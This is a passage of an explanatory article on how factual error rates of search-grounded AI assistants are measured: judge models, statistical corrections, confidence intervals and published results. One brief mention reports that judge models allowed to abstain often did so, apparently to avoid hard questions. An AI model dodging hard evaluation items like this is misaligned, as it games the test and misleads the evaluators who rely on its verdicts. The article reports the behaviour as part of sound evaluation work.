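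Readers on the discussion site Hacker News objected to the forced labels. The prompt didn't define them, and a claim can be both true and misleading. Three of the five systems had no search, and none could answer "I don't know". The software developer Simon Willison pointed to a claim that Ukraine had carried out a drone attack on Moscow on 18 May 2026, which a model without search can't check. Jordanov, posting as kostaj, replied in *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks* that an early version had allowed systems to abstain. Some abstained often, apparently to avoid hard questions, so Lenz removed the option.

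A revised version of Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, August 2026) used new claims and mostly newer models. This time the prompt defined five labels, from "True" to "False", and asked for reasoning before the verdict. All five systems could search but still couldn't abstain. They were not unanimous on 63% of the 997 claims, almost as often as before, but only 3% of the claims received both a "True" and a "False". The two versions differ in too many ways to show which change mattered, but the lack of search and the undefined labels probably caused much of the earlier conflict.

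Most of the remaining disagreement was about degree. Gemini marked 23% of the claims "False", while Perplexity's system marked only 11%. With "Mostly False" included, the figures are 28% and 27%, and all five systems fall between 23% and 28%. The choice of judge may therefore affect an overall error rate less than one would expect from the 63%, although two judges can flag different claims and still arrive at the same rate.

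Neither version measures accuracy, because nobody established the correct verdicts. Judges that agree may all be wrong, especially if they found the same faulty page. Disagreement and stated confidence can still help an evaluator decide which claims to send to a person. Verdicts were two or more steps apart on only 3% of claims where every judge rated its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 54% of claims where at least one judge rated its confidence at 6 or lower.

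### Testing judges with planted errors

Researchers can avoid having to decide who is right by inserting the errors themselves. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025), in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can we trust the judges?"), argue that people widely use automatic measures of factuality but have rarely validated them with more than anecdotes and rough agreement rates. They took 100 questions with known answers and had a model write five versions of each answer, from a faithful paraphrase to one full of errors. In an answer about American independence, the first altered version changes the date of the Declaration from 4 July to 5 August 1776, and in the last version the colonies break away from Spain instead of Britain.

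A good judge should score each version lower than the one before. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 as the judge, the rank correlation between the level of error and the score was −0.86, where −1 would be a perfect ordering. With the smaller Prometheus model, it was −0.70. Splitting the answer and the reference into claims and comparing them tracked the errors better than scoring the whole answer, which supports checking claim by claim.

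The test is limited because sorting answers by how many errors they contain is easier than spotting a single wrong date, and because the judges had the right answer to compare with, so they didn't have to find evidence. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones, which often come from a plausible web page. But with planted errors, the tester knows which claims are wrong and can directly estimate the share a judge catches.

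### Correcting the error rate

If an evaluator knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, a short formula can correct the error rate. Let *t* be the true error rate, *p* the share of claims that the judge flags, *d* its detection rate and *s* its correct-pass rate. The judge flags a share *d* of the wrong claims and a share 1 − *s* of the correct ones, so:

p = d × t + (1 − s) × (1 − t)

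Collecting the terms that contain *t* gives:

p = (d + s − 1) × t + (1 − s)

Solving for *t* gives the correction:

t = (p + s − 1) ÷ (d + s − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation. Both papers state the formula for accuracy instead of error, which swaps the roles of *d* and *s*.

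Suppose a judge flags 10% of claims, detects 90% of wrong claims and passes 95% of correct ones. The true error rate is then (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.05 ÷ 0.85, or 5.9%. Out of 1,000 claims, about 59 are wrong, and the judge flags 53 of them along with 47 of the 941 correct claims. Nearly half of its flags are therefore false alarms, even though it classifies about 95% of all claims correctly.

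False alarms outnumber missed errors here because far more claims are correct than wrong. For this judge, the two kinds of mistake balance when a third of the claims are wrong. Above that share, missed errors outnumber false alarms, and the uncorrected error rate is too low. The uncorrected rate therefore tends to make accurate assistants look worse than they are and very inaccurate ones look better.

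The evaluator has to estimate *d* and *s* from claims that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the 10% comes from 1,000 claims, and people have labelled another 100 wrong claims and 100 correct ones to test the judge. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the 95% confidence interval around 5.9% runs from about 1% to 11%. Almost all of the uncertainty from the labelled claims comes from the correct ones, so the evaluator should label many more of those. With 1,000 correct claims, the interval narrows to between about 3% and 9%.

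It may be better to have people check a sample of claims than to use a judge. If people checked 200 randomly chosen claims and found the same 5.9%, the interval would be about 3% to 9%, as narrow as the judge's with 1,100 labelled claims. Lee and colleagues make the same comparison with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two answers is better. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the correction to beat using the human labels directly, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. A judge is also more useful if the evaluator can reuse its estimated rates for many evaluations, but that assumes the rates stay the same.

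### When the correction fails

**The correction is unreliable when the judge is too weak.** If *d* and *s* add up to 1, the judge flags wrong and correct claims equally often, so its verdicts can't distinguish them and the formula divides by zero. If the sum is only slightly above 1, the corrected rate is very sensitive to the share of flagged claims. With *d* and *s* both at 55%, a change of one percentage point in that share moves the corrected rate by ten points, compared with about 1.2 points for the judge in the worked example.

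**When the assistant makes very few errors, the formula can give a negative error rate.** If the judge in the worked example flagged only 3% of claims, the formula would estimate the true error rate at −2.4%. A judge that passes 95% of correct claims should flag about 5% even when there are no errors, so either the low figure is due to chance or the estimate of *s* is wrong. Lee and colleagues cut their confidence intervals off at zero, but the evaluator still learns little more than that errors are probably rare.

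**The labelled claims differ from the ones being judged.** The labelled set may contain a larger share of wrong claims than the real answers do, because the formula doesn't use that share. But the judge must make each kind of mistake at the same rate on both sets. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction for a judge that decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The judge had correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, but none of those pairs contained two human-written comments. The paper calls it "plausible but untested" that the same rates apply to such pairs.

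**The judge errs more on one model's answers.** Suppose two assistants each get 6% of their claims wrong, and the judge detects 90% of the errors in both. It passes 95% of the first assistant's correct claims but only 90% of the second's, perhaps because the second paraphrases its sources more freely. The judge will then flag 10.1% of the first assistant's claims and 14.8% of the second's. If the evaluator corrects both figures using the judge's rates for the first assistant, the results are 6.0% and 11.5%, which widens the gap from 4.7 to 5.5 percentage points even though the two assistants are equally accurate.

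*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more serious failure with real data. On a set of biology exam questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, graded Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's. Its uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

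Estimating the judge's rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. Another method, PPI++, starts from a hand-labelled sample of each model's answers and uses the judge only to refine the result. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the shared correction again put Gemma clearly behind, although the judge's rates for the two models didn't differ significantly.

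A judge may grade some search-grounded assistants more accurately than others, because they cite different kinds of pages and some pages are harder to open. Fan and colleagues had to leave Gemini with web search out of HalluHard because their judge couldn't open the links Gemini returned. OpenAI's comparisons between its models also depend on the grader being equally accurate on both, which a single agreement figure of 75% can't show. A small hand check, like the one Oumi's verdicts received, can't show it either if it covers only one assistant.

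Fiedler recommends labelling some answers from every model before comparing the models, and publishing the judge's two rates for each model with confidence intervals. If the rates are low or differ between models, the evaluator should make a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

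## How is an error rate calculated, and why do published rates differ?

Once the judge has given its verdicts, the evaluator can calculate the claim error rate (the share of claims that are wrong) and the answer error rate (the share of answers with at least one wrong claim). The answer error rate is usually far higher, as OpenAI notes in *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), because most answers contain many claims.

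If every claim has the same chance *e* of being wrong, and errors occur independently, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with a probability of 1 − (1 − e)^n:

| Claim error rate | Answers with 4 claims | Answers with 10 claims | Answers with 30 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 19% | 40% | 79% |

Real errors often cluster in the same answer, since one bad page can make several claims wrong. This makes the answer error rate lower than the formula predicts. For example, in a political persuasion experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.6 Terra and was told to persuade with facts and evidence. It apparently had no web search, so the results are weak evidence about search-grounded answers, but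 the counts are unusually detailed. GPT-4o extracted 12,681 claims, and a version of GPT-4o with web search scored each one from 0 to 100 for accuracy.

By the researchers' standard, 545 of the claims (4.3%) were inaccurate. These claims appeared in at most 545 of the 6,324 chatbot messages across all 1,500 conversations (8.6%), and in 367 of the 1,448 conversations that contained any claims (25%). With an average of 8.8 claims per conversation, the formula predicts that 32% of conversations would contain an error. The actual figure is lower partly because some conversations contained several errors and partly because the number of claims varied.

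Even the claim error rate has two versions. An evaluator can pool all the claims, or calculate a rate for each answer and average the results. Suppose one answer has two claims and no errors, and another has eight claims and four errors. The pooled rate is four in ten, or 40%, but the average of 0% and 50% is 25%. Pooling gives long answers more weight. In the persuasion experiment the two versions are close, at 4.3% and 3.8%.

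### Three scores for the sample answer

The answer about the Eiffel Tower contains one false claim, that Gustave Eiffel drew the first design himself. Its error rate can still be 14%, 25% or 57%:

| What the evaluator counts | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the checkable claims (a, b, c, e) | c | 1 in 4, or 25% |
| All seven statements, with those that no evidence supports counted as wrong | c, d, f, g | 4 in 7, or 57% |
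| All seven statements, with opinions and the forecast counted as correct | c | 1 in 7, or 14% |

The 57% rate counts calling the tower beautiful as a factual error. Even an answer with no false claims would be scored as containing an error if it included one opinion. The 14% rate has the opposite fault, because an assistant can lower it by adding opinions. Seven more opinions would reduce it to 7%, with the same false claim still in the answer. Only the 25% rate is unaffected by the number of opinions, although it depends on how well the evaluator separates facts from opinions.

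### Unverifiable claims and refusals

A judge sometimes can't find enough evidence to decide whether a checkable claim is correct. Counting such claims as wrong can change the error rate substantially. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search snippets, and 135 remained undecided. The error rate is 45% if those 135 count as wrong, 2.8% if they count as correct, and 4.9% (nine of 185) if the evaluator leaves them out.

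Leaving out the undecided claims is the best of the three options, but it assumes that they are wrong as often as the others. They are probably wrong more often, because the web may contain nothing that contradicts an invented detail. An evaluator can test the assumption by researching a random sample of them more thoroughly. If a fifth of the sample turned out to be false, that would suggest 27 errors among the 135 undecided claims, and the overall rate would be 36 in 320, or 11%. Without such a check, the evaluator should at least report that 42% of the claims were undecided.

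The error rate also depends on how refusals are counted. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, gave no specific answer to 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. Ranking by correct answers puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If the evaluator leaves refusals out, the error rate rises from 26% to 54% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and from 75% to 76% for o4-mini.

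The best measure depends on how much a refusal harms the user. A refusal does little harm to someone who can easily look elsewhere, but a wrong answer may do a lot if they trust it. However, an assistant that refused every question would make no errors, so an error rate should be reported with the refusal rate.

### Major and minor errors

A plain error rate counts a wrong opening date the same as a wrong dose, so some evaluators count major errors separately. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports the share of answers with at least one major error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports the share with any error. The second measure would be at least as high on the same answers, so a reader comparing the two documents could mistake a change of definition for a change in the models.

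The difference can be large. In a chart that OpenAI published for GPT-5, gpt-5-thinking with browsing got 4.5% of its claims wrong on ordinary ChatGPT traffic and made a major error in 4.8% of answers. The answers averaged 7.2 correct claims, so there were about 34 wrong claims per 100 answers. Unless a few answers contained nearly all of them, most answers with errors had only minor ones.

The GPT-5.2 card does not define a "major" error. One reasonable rule is that an error is major if it could change what the reader does or concludes about the main question. By this rule, the false claim about Eiffel is minor for a tourist deciding whether to visit and major for a student writing about the tower's origins. The judge therefore needs to see the user's question as well as the claim. Severity is also partly a judgement, so two raters will probably agree on it less often than on whether the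 claim is true.

### Longer answers

An assistant can lower both error rates by writing less. To counter this, some evaluators use F1@K, a score that the developers of SAFE introduced and VeriScore adopted. It combines precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports, with recall, which here means progress towards a target of *K* supported claims. If an answer contains *C* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them:

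P = S ÷ C

R = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1@K = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

A score of 1 means the evidence supports every claim and the answer contains at least *K* claims. Song and colleagues set *K* separately for each kind of prompt, at the median number of claims per answer across all the models. *K* was 11 for prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users shared, and 26 for requests for a biography.

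The sample answer has four checkable claims, three of them correct. With *K* at 11, P is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 and R is 3 ÷ 11 = 0.27, so F1@K is 0.40. Correcting the claim about Eiffel would raise F1@K to 0.53. A longer answer with 20 claims, 14 of them supported by the evidence, has a precision of only 0.70, but its recall is 1 because 14 exceeds the target of 11. Its F1@K is 0.82, well above the corrected short answer's 0.53, despite its six unsupported claims.

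That ranking may suit someone who wants a thorough history of the tower, but not someone who asked when it opened. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours longer answers. In their tests, one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote about 16 sentences per answer and averaged 56.0 out of 100. A later version wrote about nine and averaged 43.5, and the team attributes the drop to length. The target also depends on which models are compared. Adding a few models that write long answers raises the median, which lowers the scores of short answers that haven't changed.

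F1@K is therefore not an error rate, and subtracting it from 1 does not give one. A clearer approach is to publish the claim error rate with the average number of correct claims per answer, as OpenAI's GPT-5 chart does. Scores can also be adjusted for answer length. On HealthBench, a test of answers about health, OpenAI leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged, subtracts 2.99 points for every additional 500 characters, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1,514 characters, so the adjustment raised its score from 52.1 to 55.0.

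### Where "wrong" begins

Some judges give a score instead of a verdict, which leaves the evaluator to decide what score makes a claim wrong. In the persuasion experiment, a claim had to score above 50 to count as accurate. Of the 545 claims that didn't, 284 scored exactly 50. If only scores below 50 count as inaccurate, 261 claims remain and the error rate falls by half:

| A claim is inaccurate if it scores | Inaccurate claims | Claim error rate |
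|---|---|---|
| 20 or below | 249 | 2.0% |
| below 50 | 261 | 2.1% |
| 50 or below | 545 | 4.3% |
| below 90 | about 3,800 | 30% |

Only 12 claims scored between 21 and 49, so moving the threshold within that range barely changes the error rate. The threshold's effect comes almost entirely from the claims scored exactly 50. These were probably claims the judge could not classify as true or false, rather than claims that were half true. If so, the choice between 2.1% and 4.3% again depends on whether unverifiable claims count as errors.

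The 30% in the last row is harder to interpret. A quarter of all claims scored between 51 and 89, and these may include claims that are roughly right, claims with a minor error, and correct claims for which the judge found weak evidence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took the threshold and the judging procedure from an earlier persuasion experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the automatic accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with the assessments of two professional fact-checkers. That correlation shows that the judge and the fact-checkers tended to rank messages similarly, but not that 50 is the right cut-off between accurate and inaccurate claims. To choose a threshold, an evaluator would need to have people label claims as right or wrong, then find the cut-off that best reproduces their labels.

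### What to divide by

The same errors can also produce very different rates depending on the base, the total that the evaluator divides by. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) checked a random sample of 50 conversations between people and chatbots. Most were about recommendations, feelings, politics or morals. Only 12 contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. The error rate is 75% if the base is the 12 conversations with factual claims, and 18% if it is all 50.

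Both figures are correct, but they have different denominators. An estimated 75% of conversations that contain facts also contain an error, compared with 18% of all conversations. The first figure is more relevant to someone who uses a chatbot to look things up. A headline that three-quarters of chatbot conversations contain errors would wrongly apply that figure to all conversations.

Both figures describe chatbots from 2023, not 2026. The conversations come from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants talked to 21 models between 22 November and 22 December 2023, so the models were about two and a half years old when the study of these conversations appeared in June 2026. The dataset's design also explains why so few conversations contained facts. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for two conversations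 about their values, two about something controversial and two about anything they liked, and told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale spent up to 30 minutes checking each claim and treated it as probably unsubstantiated if they found no reputable source. This rule probably raised the error count. Many of the errors they describe were small, such as slightly wrong figures, although two concerned health. They separately counted two other cases in which a model said it could help with a language-learning task and then failed to. An evaluator who treated those promises as factual claims would find errors in 11 of the 14 conversations, or 79%.

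### Which questions to ask

An error rate applies only to the kinds of questions the evaluator asked. In the persuasion experiment, the share of inaccurate claims ranged from 0.7% on one policy issue to 16.5% on another, with the same chatbot, instructions and judge. A researcher who tested only the five issues with the highest rates would have reported an error rate above 10%.

To estimate how often users see errors, an evaluator needs a random sample of real user prompts. Public sets of prompts are easier to obtain and let others repeat the test, but they can give very different error rates. With browsing, gpt-5-thinking had a claim error rate of 0.7% to 1.0% on three public sets that OpenAI used, compared with 4.5% on ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI used different procedures to grade answers to the two kinds of prompts, so the choice of prompts may not explain the whole gap.

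Evaluators sometimes choose hard questions on purpose, because they can't tell which model is better if every model does well. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on three sets chosen this way: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had reported an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI warns that the results do not show how common errors are in normal use.

The conversations that users reported also bias comparisons between models, because they come from earlier models' failures. Suppose two models each get 5% of all questions wrong, but not always the same ones. The second will look much better on a set made up entirely of the first model's errors. Running the first model again on the same questions removes only part of this advantage, since it will probably repeat many of its errors. Questions chosen without regard to how either model answered them would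 give a fairer comparison.

### How much of the difference is chance

Even with a random sample, two evaluations of the same assistant will give slightly different rates. A confidence interval shows how large this variation is likely to be. For a claim error rate *t* measured on *n* independent claims, the standard error is:

SE = √(t × (1 − t) ÷ n)

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the error rate, *t*. If 100 answers contain ten claims each and 50 of the 1,000 claims are wrong, the error rate is 5%, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, and the interval runs from 3.6% to 6.4%.

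This interval is too narrow if errors bunch together. Suppose all 50 come from five answers in which every claim is wrong, perhaps because the assistant confused two people with the same name. The evaluator has then effectively observed 100 independent answers instead of 1,000 independent claims. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for data like these, a method from the social sciences. If an answer has *m* claims, of which *w* are wrong, the formula is, apart from a negligible correction:

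SE = √(sum over all answers of (w − t × m)²) ÷ n

In the example, each of the five bad answers contributes (10 − 0.05 × 10)², or 90.25, and each of the 95 good ones contributes 0.25. The sum is 475. Dividing its square root, 21.8, by 1,000 claims gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The interval runs from 0.7% to 9.3%, about three times as wide as before.

In real data, the effect can be this large or almost zero. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. In the persuasion experiment, the clustered interval for the error rate runs from 3.9% to 4.7%, and the simple formula gives the same figures to one decimal place.

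That interval treats each conversation as a cluster. But with 60 issues and 1,500 participants, there were about 25 conversations per issue, and the chatbot may have repeated the same wrong statistic in many of them. Clustering by issue would probably give a wider interval and would be better for predicting the error rate on new issues. Similarly, when an evaluator asks each question several times, it is better to cluster by question, since repeated answers tend to share errors.

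Chance affects results more in small samples. For the 12 PRISM conversations with factual claims, the 95% interval around 75% runs from about 47% to 91% by Wilson's method, which is standard for small samples. For all 50 conversations, the interval around 18% runs from about 10% to 31%. More conversations with the same 2023 chatbots would narrow both intervals but would not make the results more representative of current chatbots.

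To compare two assistants, Miller advises giving both the same questions and analysing the difference on each question. This removes much of the variation caused by questions that are hard for every assistant. If each assistant's error rate has a standard error of one percentage point, the standard error of the difference is 1.41 points when their results are uncorrelated and 1.0 when the correlation is 0.5. *evalci* (2026), a free program for comparing models, handles paired questions and repeated answers. According to its documentation, two tests of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. None of these intervals accounts for the judge's own mistakes, which need the separate correction for detection and correct-pass rates.

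### What a report should disclose

Raw counts are more useful than any single percentage, because readers can apply their own rules to them. The 2.1% for the persuasion experiment is possible to calculate only because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr published the number of claims that scored exactly 50. A report should include at least the following:

- the assistant, the version of the model, whether search was on, and the dates of the answers and of the check
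- where the questions came from, how the evaluator chose them, and how many there were
- the rule for choosing which statements to check, and how many statements the evaluator set aside
- the verification source, and whether it was independent of the pages that the assistant cited
- the judge, its instructions, and its detection and correct-pass rates for each assistant
- the number of claims that were correct, wrong and unverifiable, with the threshold if the judge gave scores
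- the claim error rate and the answer error rate, each with its base, and the definition of a major error if the report uses one
- the number of refusals and the average number of correct claims per answer
- confidence intervals, with the number and kind of clusters, and question-by-question differences if the report compares assistants

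## How often are search-grounded answers wrong?

No single error rate covers search-grounded answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 thinking model got 4.5% of its claims wrong on ordinary ChatGPT questions, Google's AI Overviews got about 9% of short factual questions wrong, and journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers about the news. The ChatGPT and Google figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of claims and the second a share of answers, the questions were different, and OpenAI graded its own product. Comparisons are reasonably safe only between models that the same people tested in the same way.

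### OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT

OpenAI can test its models on the kinds of questions people really ask, which outsiders can't easily do. In August 2025 it published results for four models with browsing switched on, using prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic. A grading model with web access checked the answers for errors.

| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
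|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The 4.5% error rate is for the model that ChatGPT reserved for harder problems. According to OpenAI, a faster model, gpt-5-main, answered most questions. It got 9.6% of its claims wrong, so a typical user in 2025 probably saw an error rate closer to 10% than to 5%.

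Shorter answers explain little of the thinking model's improvement over o3. The thinking model made nearly as many correct claims per answer as o3, but about 34 wrong claims per 100 answers, compared with about 112 for o3. The comparison between gpt-5-main and GPT-4o is less clear. gpt-5-main made 13% fewer correct claims per answer than GPT-4o, which may partly explain why its answer error rate was 44% lower but its claim error rate was only 26% lower.

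A year later, OpenAI switched to prompts chosen for their difficulty. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that August's update, compares two new models with GPT-5.5 Instant, which they replaced in ChatGPT. The comparison uses three sets of prompts: medical, legal and financial questions; fact-heavy conversations; and user-reported conversations. Sol, the larger model, had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. Luna, the smaller one, had rates over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% lower on the other two sets.

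Taking 60% off the 2025 figures would not give a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT is wrong now, because the 60% reduction is relative to GPT-5.5 Instant, not GPT-5, and applies to harder questions. A reduction of that size could mean a fall from 10% to 4% or from 40% to 16%. Error rates can be much higher on difficult questions. In HalluHard's conversations, for example, about 30% of claims failed even for the strongest model with web search.

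OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports a test based on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. The test measures whether Astra's answer contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. The second measure is probably easier to grade reliably, because the grader knows which mistake to look for. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged one, especially at settings that allow very little reasoning. OpenAI doesn't say in its descriptions of the GPT-5.6 and Astra tests whether the models could search, so these tests are weaker evidence about search-grounded answers than the 2025 results.

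Astra's published hallucination rate also changed within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement. Early copies gave the rate as 4.2%, one from later that afternoon gave 2%, and by the next day it was 4.2% again. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI explained that results on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run.

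A few percentage points is a large difference when the rate is 4.2%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't calculate a confidence interval. With 500 independent answers, the interval around 4.2% would run from about 2.4% to 6.0%, and with 5,000 from about 3.6% to 4.8%. The article also doesn't make clear whether the 4.2% refers to answers with any error or to answers that repeat the flagged error. Astra is well ahead of Sol in both versions of the figures, so the dispute is mainly about the size of the improvement.

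### Google's AI Overviews

Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews twice. According to the Miami Herald, 85% were correct in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, and 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded to Gemini 3. But the share of correct overviews whose sources did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. These figures suggest that the share of all overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%, close to the 39% that Oumi reports for Gemini 3. Oumi also checked individual claims and found that the cited sources supported 67% of them.

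Both rounds started from SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, but the percentages cover fewer overviews. Some searches produced no overview, even after several attempts. Oumi also left out every overview with a citation that wasn't a link to a specific passage on a web page, such as a link to a PDF, or with a cited passage it couldn't find. This allowed it to check the exact text that Google claimed to have used. But the 91% doesn't measure the accuracy of the excluded overviews, which may be higher or lower.

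Checking only the linked passages also makes the 67% a strict measure of support. A claim that the linked passage doesn't support may be supported elsewhere on the same page, where a reader following the link could find it. Oumi acknowledges that Google's model may have seen other parts of the page, or pages that the overview doesn't list. One of the hand checks of the support judge's verdicts found no false positives and about 3% false negatives, but it covered only 25 accurate overviews.

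Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. It prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own cleaned-up version. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about 3% of each other. That is a weak defence, since three percentage points would be a third of the 9% error rate. It also doesn't answer the objection about what people search for. SimpleQA is full of obscure questions, and everyday searches may well produce fewer errors.

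The Miami Herald reports that Google provides tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour. Google processes more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would make about 51 million of them wrong. This calculation assumes that every search produces an overview, but some searches in Oumi's own test did not. It also assumes that ordinary searches go wrong as often as SimpleQA questions do, which nobody has shown.

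### Hard questions with the same search engine

Oumi tested a finished product, so its results depend on both Gemini and Google's search engine. FACTS Search, part of the FACTS Leaderboard, separates the model's effect from the search engine's by having every model use Brave. Cheng and colleagues published results in December 2025 for models that each answered 1,884 questions, which usually require several searches. One question was in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency granted a special status to a drug identified only by its database number.

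People wrote 328 of the questions, and software generated the rest from Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts. Three raters had to agree that each reference answer was correct, the only possible answer, and unlikely to change within five years. Gemini 2.0 Flash compared the models' answers with the reference answers. The table shows five of the 15 models, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the other figures.

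| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Wrong | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 9.1% | 13.2% | 85.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 73.2% | 16.9% | 9.9% | 88.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 22.2% | 8.0% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 62.4% | 13.0% | 24.6% | 71.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave the fewest wrong answers of all 15 models because it declined to answer more than a fifth of the questions. GPT-5.1 did much worse than the older GPT-5, perhaps partly because it searched less (an average of 3.3 searches per question, compared with 4.3).

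Google built this test and its own model came first, but the choice of questions probably didn't help Gemini. The question writers kept only questions that Gemini 1.5 couldn't answer even with search, and the team later removed those that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without it. These filters may have put older Gemini models at a disadvantage. They also make the error rates higher than they would be on a random sample of questions. Giving every model the same search engine makes the comparison fairer, but the results are weak evidence of how accurate ChatGPT or Gemini is when people use them with their own search systems.

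### Questions about the day's news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six models with their own search tools on news that was only hours old. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they collected articles from six regional BBC services, in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They used Gemini 3 Flash to turn the articles into 2,100 five-option multiple-choice questions. The models could not have learned the answers in training, but they could sometimes guess them.

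Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its narrow lead over Grok 4 is weak evidence that it is more accurate. The BBC may also give some companies' crawlers more access to its site than others, which would help those companies' models find the right article.

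Real users don't get five answer options. Suzgun and colleagues repeated the test on one day's questions in April, with and without the options. Without them, accuracy fell by 11 to 13 percentage points for the best systems and by 16 to 17 on average. If the same drop applied to the February questions, even the leading models would have got about one in six wrong. This is a rough estimate because it applies one day's result to a different two-week period.

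The test is also stricter than it looks, because an answer counts as correct only if it matches a particular BBC article. One question asked how many detainees linked to the Islamic State group had been moved from Syria to Iraq, according to a named spokesperson. On a developing story, another reliable outlet may report a different number, and a model that relied on that outlet would be marked wrong even though it made nothing up.

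Accuracy was 79% in Hindi, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. The models' use of English sources may explain part of this gap. When answering Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages often gave different details from the Hindi article. Across all languages, over 70% of the errors occurred because the model didn't find the right source. When models found the right source, they usually answered correctly.

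Models did much worse when the team put a false detail in a question, much as a user might misremember a name or a date. Models that scored between 88% and 96% on well-formed questions scored between 19% and 70% on these, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. A test with only well-formed questions will therefore underestimate how often people get wrong answers, although nobody knows what share of real questions contain such mistakes.

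### News answers judged by journalists

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had journalists at 22 broadcasters read whole answers to look for faults that a multiple-choice test can't detect, such as misleading summaries and invented quotations. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 2,709 answers in 14 languages from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants wrote them in May and June 2025 in response to 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" The announcement by EBU (2025) mentions more than 3,000 responses, but that total includes answers to extra questions from individual broadcasters, which the main percentages exclude.

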